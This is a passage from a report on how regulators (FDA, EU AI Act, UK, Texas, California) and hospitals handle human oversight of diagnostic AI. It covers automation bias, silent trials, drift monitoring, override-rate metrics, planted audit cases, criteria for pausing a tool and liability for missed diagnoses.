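Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion for non-device software, and that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes this software as potentially "non-device", which goes further than the FDA's wording. A hospital that buys such a tool may be buying what is legally a device that the FDA has never reviewed.

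The policy also depends on the software ruling out alternatives correctly. If the software wrongly ranks pneumonia first in a list of possible diagnoses, the doctor may still see a blood clot in the lung on the list and consider it. If the software shows only pneumonia, the doctor may have no reason to suspect that it ruled out the clot too soon.

Small changes to a tool can bring it back under the FDA's oversight. The agency would use its discretion not to regulate a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. That discretion would not apply if the program predicted heart problems in the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic variants whose relevance to the recommendation nobody has established. Programs that predict death or complications 90 days after a lung transplant can qualify for the same discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger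 note that the FDA doesn't specify which time frames are acceptable, so the maker of a program that predicts events one week ahead has to guess whether it qualifies.

### What it means to review the basis

The fourth criterion comes closest to a definition of human oversight. The FDA recommends that makers tell the professional:

- who should use the software, and for which patients
- what information it needs and how good that information must be
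- how it produces recommendations, in plain language
- what data the maker used to develop and test it, and how well it performed
- what is missing or unusual in the information about this patient

In one example from Innolitics' transcript, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram by analysing the patient's record, including the radiologist's report. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, the use isn't urgent, and the clinician has enough time and training to assess the studies. Despite the large training set, the program is still a device because the clinician can't see exactly which information it used, which factors drove the recommendation, or whether the maker tested it on cases separate from those used to build it.

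Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion because the FDA considers it unlikely that a professional would have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. A program that uses a patient's medical record to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even though it doesn't analyze images.

It is less clear how an LLM could meet the criterion. The FDA wants the clinician to understand how the logic applied to the particular patient, but an LLM's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But the agency accepts a summary of the general method and lets makers use other approaches. For example, a maker could link each suggestion to the laboratory results and guideline passages that support it, so that the clinician could check the evidence without knowing how the model works.

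The larger weakness is that the criterion concerns what a clinician *can* review and doesn't require proof that clinicians do so or catch errors. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Software that a doctor is able to check can therefore stay outside device regulation, even if most doctors would accept its wrong answers.

The FDA can assess the evidence for a medical device's particular intended use, which may or may not include a clinician's review. Device status therefore does not guarantee a human check. For example, the eye-screening system IDx-DR is a device, but it works autonomously.

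### Did the FDA drop automation bias?

The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, according to Gonzalez and Newberger and to Cooley. Sheppard Mullin is therefore only half right when it reports that the FDA removed the discussion and concludes that software can now do more without becoming a device.

Under the fourth criterion in the current text, the FDA still considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it judges whether a professional can independently review a recommendation. It also warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent.

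The move may even make the factor harder to avoid. Regulators can use enforcement discretion to excuse software that fails the third criterion by giving a single answer, but only if it meets the other criteria. A maker therefore can't rely on the new policy if its design leaves the professional no real chance to review the answer.

A better criticism from Cooley is that the FDA supports its concern with one conference paper from 2004. The FDA's case would be stronger with newer evidence, such as the trial in which physicians scored 14 points lower after receiving planted errors. Evidence for the FDA's claim that urgency increases automation bias is more mixed. In the experiment with pathologists, time pressure made the harm from wrong AI estimates larger but not more frequent.

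Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance changed overall. Sheppard Mullin sees a significant shift, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation because many existing policies remain. Covington is clearly right about image-reading tools, but the change is larger for software that produces risk scores or a single diagnosis from notes. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that such software may harm patients if nobody has properly validated it.

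### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

The AI Act divides the work of oversight between the "provider", usually the maker, and the "deployer", such as a hospital that uses the tool. European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The maker can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

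- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require someone to check every result. A hospital might therefore supervise an eye-screening tool through regular monitoring, but have someone read every case from a riskier tool. The article requires two people to confirm a result only when software identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as their face. It has no such rule for diagnosis and does not oblige a breast screening programme to keep double reading.

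Oversight under the Act particularly targets risks that remain after the maker has met the other requirements. Those requirements include risk management, data quality, record keeping and accuracy, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out. A maker whose tool flags too many healthy people should therefore try to reduce the false alarms before relying on clinicians to deal with the rest.

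Under Article 26, the hospital's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Naming whichever doctor is on duty isn't enough if that doctor can't read the images without the software. The hospital must also follow the maker's instructions for use. Before it introduces a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected staff and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

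The Act also has an AI literacy duty that isn't limited to high-risk tools. Makers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty, so they now have to take measures that support AI literacy. A hospital could more easily meet the new duty by offering staff a course, even if it doesn't help them recognise a wrong diagnosis.

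### When the Act reaches medical devices

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as grading students, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices.

According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a diagnostic tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most medical AI meets both conditions, including software that reads images or supports clinical decisions. A few low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves can fall outside this category.

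The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. A feature that only makes a device more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. This may exempt a scheduling feature inside a scanner, for example. It doesn't exempt diagnostic software that is a medical device in its own right, because such software can be high-risk without being a component of another product.

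The device industry wanted the AI requirements to apply only through medical device law. The European Parliament proposed a change in that direction, but the final agreement left it out, so makers will have to comply with both sets of rules. The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. It is not yet clear whether it will treat any part of Article 14 as a duplicate.

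The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise device law and change how the AI Act lists that law. According to Taylor Wessing, device law would become the main framework for medical devices, and the AI Act would apply to them only to a limited extent. If lawmakers adopt the proposal before August 2028, Article 14 of the AI Act in its present form may never apply to diagnostic tools.

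According to Legal 500, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. A private clinic that buys a tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years before Articles 14 and 26 applied to the tool, if they ever did. The clinic can still write the same requirements into its contract with the maker.

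### WHO, the United Kingdom and American states

In its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, WHO advised governments that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. The advice is not legally binding, and it doesn't require a clinician to read every image. WHO accepts software in place of the human reader in tuberculosis screening, for example, where people keep control by choosing the cut-off and confirming positive results.

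The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Its medicines and devices regulator treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it for diagnosis, under regulations from 2002. Data protection law deals with human involvement more directly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision about a person counts as solely automated unless a human has "meaningful" involvement in it, and extra conditions apply to automated decisions that use health data. A doctor who approves every result without looking might not count as meaningfully involved.

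Texas comes closer to a general duty to review AI output. Under Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates, following the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use it. However, a practitioner could read an AI-written record carefully and still miss an error visible only in the original scan.

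Two California laws that took effect in January 2025 apply to narrower uses of AI. One requires a notice on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The other prevents health insurers from letting AI alone decide that care is medically unnecessary.

### What professionals ask for

In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies on AI in clinical decisions and health insurance. It wants AI to assist with decisions, not make them autonomously. It opposes replacing physician review with AI in insurers' coverage decisions, and wants physicians with appropriate expertise to review those decisions. It also calls for regular audits of insurers' tools, including after a significant change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

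The AMA's policy is less specific about tools that advise doctors. The AMA plans to work with regulators, developers and medical societies on standards for evidence, validation and explanations. Its general principle also fits poorly with autonomous eye screening. The AMA represents physicians, who have a professional interest in keeping control of these decisions. Its safety concerns may still be valid, but physician review should require evidence of its value, as AI does.

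In *Investigating expectations and needs regarding the use of large language models*, Vladika, Fichtl and Matthes (2026) asked 120 people at five Bavarian university hospitals how well an LLM would have to perform in two uses. The respondents were 70 medical students, 36 physicians and 14 administrators, surveyed between April and October 2024.

| Use of the LLM | Would accept the level of an average specialist, or lower | Wanted better than an average specialist |
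|---|---|---|
| Screening by untrained health staff | 52 (43%) | 68 (57%) |
| Diagnostic advice to physicians | 24 (20%) | 96 (80%) |

More than twice as many respondents would accept average or weaker performance from AI used for screening as from AI that advises physicians. Vladika and colleagues suggest that people see less danger in screening because later care can correct the errors. A good confirming test can correct a false alarm, but a person whom the software wrongly clears may get no later care. The researchers acknowledge that untrained staff are also less likely to notice the mistake.

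American law exempts decision-support software from medical device regulation only if it is for health professionals, partly because they can judge its recommendations. The EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent. A screening programme can still use less skilled staff safely if its safeguards don't depend on them to catch errors.

Professionals in the survey also readily accepted review as a safeguard. One scenario described a specialist who has an LLM answer patients' questions during a pandemic and only reviews the answers before sending them. Of the 36 physicians, 33 approved. But 64% of all respondents thought their institution was not properly equipped to introduce LLMs, and the most common suggestion for improvement was education about AI.

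These results can't be the basis for a legal standard. Taking part was voluntary, so the sample probably has too many people who already like the technology, and psychiatry and neurology were overrepresented. The respondents also answered before newer models came out and before the recent trials of automation bias.

### Is a required reviewer enough?

Critics object that requiring human review achieves nothing if the reviewer lacks the competence, time, information or authority to disagree with the AI. The experiments on wrong AI advice support this objection. Current rules cover these four conditions unevenly.

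| | FDA's fourth criterion | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Texas Senate Bill 1188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training to understand the basis | Competence and training | Licensed practitioner |
| Time | Excludes urgent uses | Not stated, perhaps part of "support" | Not stated |
| Information | Inputs, method, test results and gaps | Abilities, limits and meaning of output | AI-created records |
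| Authority | Professional's own judgement decides | Power to override or stop | Not stated |

The FDA and the EU partly address the objection that oversight can amount to a signature, since both describe more than that. Instead of setting exact rules, they say oversight must fit the use. A five-minute minimum for each review, for example, would be far too long for an obvious fracture and too short for a complicated medical history. Article 14 of the EU AI Act therefore ties oversight measures to risk, and the FDA excludes urgent uses but sets no minimum time for the rest.

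This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves the time spent on each check as the weakest point. In the screening example, clinicians could check the 2,075 flagged people in about 173 hours at five minutes each, or about 35 hours at one minute each. A hospital that chose one minute could still produce training certificates and a policy allowing staff to overrule the software, and an inspector who looked only at those documents would not see how short the checks were.

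In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) consider the Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias difficult to enforce. They also argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on makers and doesn't adequately address how a tool's design and surroundings cause the bias. For example, an on-screen warning won't help much if a hospital allows only ten seconds to review each case.

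*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports an alternative proposed by the researcher Ben Green. An institution that wants to use AI would have to justify its use and evaluate the system, and its plan would then need democratic review and approval. Public votes on individual hospital tools would be impractical, but a screening programme could publish its evidence and let an independent committee decide.

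If a maker relies on clinicians to catch its tool's errors, regulators could also ask for evidence that they do. The maker could give typical users a set of cases that includes known false alarms and missed disease, allow them the time they would have in practice, and report how many errors they corrected. The study in which 108 doctors judged skin lesions with DermaSensor comes close to this, since it measured the doctors' decisions as well as the device's accuracy. Reporting separate results for the cases where the device was wrong would show whether the doctors' review protected patients.

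## How hospitals test and monitor oversight

The law leaves many practical decisions to the hospital, such as who looks after an AI tool, how long clinicians spend on each check, and when to switch the tool off. The hospital can also learn which of its patients later turned out to have the disease, so it is well placed to find out whether its checks work.

### An owner, a committee and a list of permitted uses

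The AMA offers health systems an eight-step toolkit called *Governance for Augmented Intelligence*. The first step is to make senior executives accountable for AI (Justice, 2025, *To implement health AI, first decide who’s accountable*). Below the executives, committees review the AI tools, and staff in each specialty help adapt them to their own work.

An executive responsible for every tool in a hospital is unlikely to notice when one of them starts to fail. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* therefore recommends a named clinical owner as well as a committee. It also advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use, since an update can change a tool's sensitivity, as one did with CAD4TB.

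The AMA toolkit also calls for a written policy on permitted and prohibited uses. *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization's needs* (Henry, 2025) gives drafting research summaries as an example of a permitted use and typing patients' health information into public AI tools as a prohibited one. A diagnostic tool needs narrower wording. A hospital might limit software that flags chest X-rays to adult patients and to the two X-ray machines on which the hospital tested it. It might also require a radiologist to read every flagged image the same day, and forbid staff to send a patient home just because the software flagged nothing. An auditor can check each of these points against the records.

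Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* notes that most health systems already use AI but relatively few have worked out how to govern it. UW Health in Wisconsin has published its method in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022). At first, each AI tool had its own working group. The groups knew their subjects well, but nobody had a view of all the tools, so UW Health set up a central committee of clinicians, data scientists, IT staff and specialists in ethics and equity.

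Anyone who wants to introduce a tool at UW Health first fills in part of a form. If the committee takes up the proposal, it appoints a subcommittee for that tool. The subcommittee completes the form, tests the tool on UW Health's own data, and keeps meeting after launch to monitor the tool.

By August 2022, the committee had overseen ten deployments and two retirements, and had rejected one tool for poor performance before deployment. One application predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. It became unnecessary when the department grew busier and increased its daily staffing.

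Liao and colleagues count the retirements as evidence that their monitoring works, but both tools still performed well when the hospital removed them. The account shows that the committee could stop a poor tool before launch, but not that it could detect one that got worse in use. It also doesn't give the number of AI errors that clinicians caught.

The committee doesn't necessarily oversee FDA-approved devices that the hospital can't modify and whose performance is well known, such as software that reads retinal photographs. The AMA advises hospitals to monitor every tool, whatever its risk level. That is the safer policy, because retinal software can be autonomous, and a new camera could change its results even if the software stays the same. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may miss some AI because it is built into a larger product.

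### Past cases, then a silent trial

The cheapest test is to run the tool on the hospital's own past cases. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, places this test before a limited trial, full deployment and long-term surveillance. If the tool does badly, the hospital can reject it before it affects any patient's care.

A tool that does well on past cases may still fail on new ones. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on new patients but hides its output from the clinicians who treat them. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants had an obstruction that would need surgery.

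| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, past scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial, image files corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained model, second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every scan. Anyone who looked only at the sensitivity would have thought it perfect.

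The main cause of the model's poor performance on the new images was their file format. The old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the model's performance. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and differed in how often the left or right kidney was affected, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51.

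Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and tested it on new patients. It still flagged nearly half of the scans without an obstruction. They report a sensitivity above 90% in every group of patients, but some groups were tiny. The second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls, and a perfect score on six scans is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

An English hospital trust used a similar trial of chest X-ray software to choose settings and prepare safety documents, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists for such trials and that researchers use varying methods and terms. An international project called CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the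 Toronto study, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

Before a silent trial starts, the hospital must decide what to do if the hidden output suggests an emergency that the treating clinicians have missed. If the tool looks for bleeding in the brain, for example, a radiologist outside the treating team could examine flagged scans the same day and call the ward about any real bleed. The researchers should record these calls, because the calls change patient care, which the trial was not meant to affect.

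### Limited use and reporting standards

A silent trial measures how often the tool is wrong, but not how often clinicians catch its errors, because they don't see its output. The hospital can start to measure this when a small group of clinicians uses the tool with patients.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that early clinical studies follow the DECIDE-AI reporting standard and examine automation bias, overrides and disruption to clinicians' work. For later randomised trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI covers the published results. These standards help readers judge a study but don't set a minimum level of performance, so a report could meet DECIDE-AI in full and still show that clinicians missed most of the tool's errors.

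### Do users notice when a tool gets worse?

A tool that passes all these tests may still perform worse later. This is called drift, and it can happen when patients, equipment or software change. Hospitals might hope that clinicians who use the tool every day will notice.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people in Germany. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were doctors in specialist training and 11 were experienced doctors.

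Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers had edited the recommendations so that accuracy fell across four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% in the first block to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the fourth. In the last block, the on-screen picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

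Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others answered first and could change their answers after seeing it. After every fifth recording, all participants rated their trust in the system.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block, and in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, just 6 participants (12.5%) reported noticing that the AI was getting less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

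Participants corrected many more errors than one would guess from these numbers. There were only two possible answers, and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so each correct answer meant overriding the AI. Participants overrode 58% of its recommendations in that block, compared with at most about 29% in the first block, based on their accuracy there. The override rate therefore at least doubled. A count of overrides would have shown this, but most participants did not report a change.

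Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Those who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers over the four blocks, but the answers did not become significantly less accurate.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help either. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The Everett trial did not settle whether deciding first protects patients when the AI is wrong, and this experiment found no such protection. The groups were small, though, and the mismatched pictures may have affected them differently.

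The experiment was artificial in other ways. Participants had no patient to examine, and real tools rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The researchers also can't separate the effects of the wrong recommendations and the mismatched pictures. But real drift would often be harder to notice, because it is slower and clinicians may not learn the right answer for months. Suppose a screening tool's sensitivity drops from 95% to 85% at a prevalence of 1%. In the 1,000 cases a clinician sees each year, the tool would miss about one more diagnosis, and the clinician might never hear about it.

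A hospital therefore can't rely on individual users to detect drift and has to make somebody responsible for measuring it. According to the AMA, the monitoring team should include at least a clinician who champions the tool, a data scientist or statistician who knows it, and an administrator (Henry, 2025, *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What’s next?*).

### What to measure

The team needs to monitor the tool, the people who check it and what happens to patients afterwards.

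| Measure | Source | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity and specificity | Confirmed diagnoses, including some in unflagged people | More missed disease or false alarms |
| Flag rate | The tool's log | A change in patients, equipment or software |
| Override rate | AI output compared with the final decision | A change in the tool or in clinicians' trust |
| Errors caught | Confirmed diagnoses or test cases | Clinicians approve wrong outputs |
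| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | Confirmed diagnoses or test cases | Clinicians reject good advice |
| Time per check | Times when a case was opened and closed | Checks too short to be real |
| Results by patient group | The measures above, split by age, sex or machine | A failure that the average hides |
| Completed follow-up | Appointment and laboratory records | Flagged people who never had the confirming test |

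*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that an AI tool can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one group of patients. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on prostate biopsy software, recommends recording the AI's output and the final diagnosis for each case, along with whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output, and why. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether the pathologist agreed with the AI's output or accepted it despite disagreeing.

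The override rate is easy to collect and easy to misread. The table shows four imaginary clinics that each checked 1,000 outputs.

| | Wrong AI outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 100 | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Clinic B | 100 | 15 | 90 | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| Clinic C | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Clinic D | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.4% |

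Clinics A and B have the same override rate, but B ends up with twice as many errors because its clinicians mostly overrule the AI when it is right. Clinics C and D both have low override rates, but C's clinicians approve nearly everything, including 95 wrong outputs, while D's tool rarely needs correcting.

The override rate is more informative when the hospital also knows how often the tool is wrong. If the tool makes errors in 10% of cases and clinicians override it in only 1%, at least 9% of cases end with an uncorrected error.

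### How soon the figures can show a change

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people a year for a disease with a prevalence of 1%, using a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The tool finds 90 of the 100 people with the disease. For a measured share *p* of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*]

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so after a year the hospital knows only that the sensitivity is probably between 84% and 96%. To reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80% between two periods, it would need about 200 people with the disease in each, which means 20,000 screens per period. It would also have to wait for missed cases to be discovered.

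The tool flags 2,070 of the 10,000 people, or 20.7%. The hospital can calculate this flag rate without waiting for diagnoses, and with 10,000 people the margin of error is less than 1 percentage point. If specificity fell to 70%, the flag rate would rise to 30.6%. In a week with about 200 people screened, the tool would flag about 61 instead of 41.

The team also needs a rule for when to investigate. With a 95% range, a weekly check would give two or three false alarms a year. A range of three standard errors, here from about 12% to 29%, would give roughly one false alarm in seven years, and the team would still probably detect the rise to 30.6% within two weeks.

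However, a steady flag rate doesn't show that the tool is still finding disease, because at this prevalence more than 95% of the flags are false alarms. If the sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% and the specificity stayed the same, the tool would miss ten more people, but the flag rate would only fall from 20.7% to 20.6%.

A change in the flag rate doesn't show what caused it. More flags on chest X-rays could come from a software update, a new machine, or a winter with a lot of pneumonia. The team can narrow down the cause by comparing flag rates across machines and patient groups, and by rerunning the tool on a stored set of old images. If the results for the old images have changed, the software is responsible. If not, the team should look at the patients and the equipment.

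Hospitals with few cases can pool their data. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which lets hospitals compare a tool's performance with results elsewhere, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). If the tool's results get worse at only one hospital, the cause is probably local.

### Planted test cases and blind re-reading

None of these figures directly measures how many of the tool's errors clinicians catch. A hospital can estimate this by planting test cases among the real ones. It takes old cases with confirmed diagnoses and wrong AI outputs, removes the patients' identities, and adds the cases to the ordinary worklist. It should also include some cases with correct outputs to measure how often clinicians wrongly overturn them.

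If clinicians correct 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated correction rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That is precise enough for a department to judge whether it catches most errors or few. It is little help in judging one clinician, because the margin for someone who saw ten of the cases would be about 30 points.

Errors planted to test oversight should resemble the tool's real errors, and a silent trial is a good source of examples. Clinicians may recognise a test case if it has no earlier images or no matching patient record. If they see many test cases, they may also become more careful than usual, and the test would then overstate how well they normally catch errors.

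Staff should know that the hospital uses test cases, but not which cases are tests, and should agree beforehand on who sees the results. If a hospital punishes individuals for missing test cases, its staff will learn to look for test cases. The system must prevent a planted result from reaching a real patient's record or triggering treatment. In an emergency department, even reading a test case could delay somebody's care, so the hospital may have to run the test in quiet hours. It should never plant a wrong output in the case of a patient who is waiting for a diagnosis.

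In blind re-reading, a second clinician reads a sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's output or the first clinician's decision. If the two disagree, a third clinician or a further test settles the matter. This method finds real errors, but it may find very few. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 500 cases would contain about five people with the disease, and re-reading it at five minutes per case would take about 42 hours.

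The hospital can find missed disease faster by re-reading flagged cases that clinicians dismissed than by re-reading cases the tool never flagged. In the earlier example of checking flagged cases, a re-reader would find one missed case in about 250 dismissed flags, compared with one in 1,600 unflagged people. The hospital still needs to re-read some unflagged cases to estimate how much disease both the tool and the clinicians missed. This estimate will be too low if the second reader overlooks the same subtle cases as the first.

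If the re-reader finds disease, the hospital must contact the patient, so it should re-read cases within days or weeks, while treatment can still help, rather than save them for an annual audit.

### Who watches what: a head-CT example

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers according to what people can see and change, and applies this framework to software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and other urgent problems.

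| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist on duty | One patient's scan and the AI's output | Override the output, ask for a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Error patterns, flag rates, overrides | Restrict or suspend the tool, have it retrained |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audits, incident reports, approved uses | Require changes, withdraw approval |

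Suppose, after an update to one of the hospital's scanners, the software starts to mistake harmless calcium deposits for bleeding. The radiologist on duty correctly dismisses three of these false alarms in one night. Each patient is safe, but three don't look unusual to someone who sees only one shift.

The senior radiologist sees the weekly flag rate rise and traces all the extra flags to one scanner. The clinical lead stops using the software with that scanner and informs the maker. A compliance officer then checks whether the hospital has to report the fault.

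The example shows why the radiologist should report even errors that were easy to correct. An override protects one patient, and the systemic layer can protect later patients only if somebody reports the error. Gaube and colleagues also warn of confusion over who is responsible. The senior radiologist and the safety officer may each assume that the other is watching the flag rate when neither is. Making one named person responsible for it would prevent this.

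Software can also help the radiologist on duty. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that hospitals commonly don't monitor radiology AI once it is in use. They tested a monitoring system on 2,919 head-CT studies. The system rates how far to trust a commercial tool's result for each patient, without access to the tool's inner workings. It helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the tool.

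The framework is for planning oversight, and Gaube and colleagues have not tested the head-CT arrangement in a hospital. The framework's main practical use is to show where nobody has been assigned an oversight role. For example, a hospital that can name the radiologist on duty but nobody for the second row of the table has no one to detect drift.

### When to pause or withdraw a tool

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, finds that explicit criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a tool are repeatedly recommended. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is little direct evidence of how hospitals do this in practice.

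The hospital should write its criteria before launch, because a department that has come to depend on a tool will be tempted to explain away bad results. For the head-CT software, the rules might be:

- If the weekly flag rate leaves its expected range, the owner investigates within one working day.
- If the software misses a large bleed, the safety team reviews the case the same day and looks for similar ones.
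- If the maker updates the software or the hospital changes a scanner, the new combination goes through a short silent trial first.
- If test cases show that radiologists catch fewer than an agreed share of errors, the hospital changes how they work with the software, or stops using it.

The duty radiologist should be able to stop using the software at once, without waiting for a committee. Restarting should require the owner's approval and evidence that the fault is gone.

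A hospital can safely pause an AI tool only if it can do the work without it. Where head-CT software only advises, radiologists already read every scan and can continue to do so during a pause. In a screening programme where software clears most mammograms by itself, a pause would suddenly leave radiologists with thousands more images to read, so the programme needs to arrange extra readers in advance.

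Switching the tool off also does not help people it has already wrongly cleared. The owner should use the logs to find when the fault began, and clinicians should then re-read the cases from that date on, starting with those where a missed diagnosis would do the most harm.

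## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong

A hospital that re-reads old scans will sometimes find a cancer it could have found much earlier. The patient will want to know who is responsible, and the answer depends on the kind of responsibility they mean.

Suppose an AI marks a small nodule on a man's chest CT scan, but the radiologist takes it for a harmless scar and reports the scan as normal. Eighteen months later the nodule proves to be cancer. This section calls that case the dismissed flag. In a second case, the shared miss, the AI doesn't mark the nodule and the radiologist doesn't see it either, and it again proves to be cancer.

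### Four kinds of responsibility

Responsibility for the check depends on who was supposed to do what. In both cases the radiologist had to read the scan, and the hospital had to provide enough time and working equipment.

Professional accountability means having to justify one's work to an employer or a licensing body, such as an American state medical board or the General Medical Council in the United Kingdom. A licensing body can act even if no patient was harmed. It would probably be harder on a radiologist who approved the AI's result without opening the scan than on one who studied a nodule and misjudged it.

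Legal liability here means having to pay compensation, and it normally requires that someone's conduct or product harmed the patient. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could reasonably have done.

A person can have one kind of responsibility without the others. Suppose the AI missed a nodule and the radiologist never opened the scan, but the nodule was too faint for any careful radiologist to see. She failed to do the check, deserves blame and could lose her licence, but a court would probably award the patient nothing because a proper reading would not have found the cancer. A radiologist who examines a nodule flagged by the AI carefully and dismisses it for good reasons may still lose in court.

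### Negligence

A negligence claim alleges that somebody was careless. In both American and German law, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). British law has the same basic structure.

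To decide whether a doctor breached the duty of care, a court asks what a careful doctor would have done. If the AI marked a nodule and the radiologist dismissed the mark, that does not prove negligence, since careful radiologists dismiss many marks and are occasionally wrong. But the mark makes it harder to argue that nobody could have noticed the nodule. If the AI and the radiologist both missed the nodule, the court would ask whether a careful radiologist would have seen it without the software. The AI's miss is a weak defence for someone whose job was to read the scan, though it may suggest that the nodule was hard to see.

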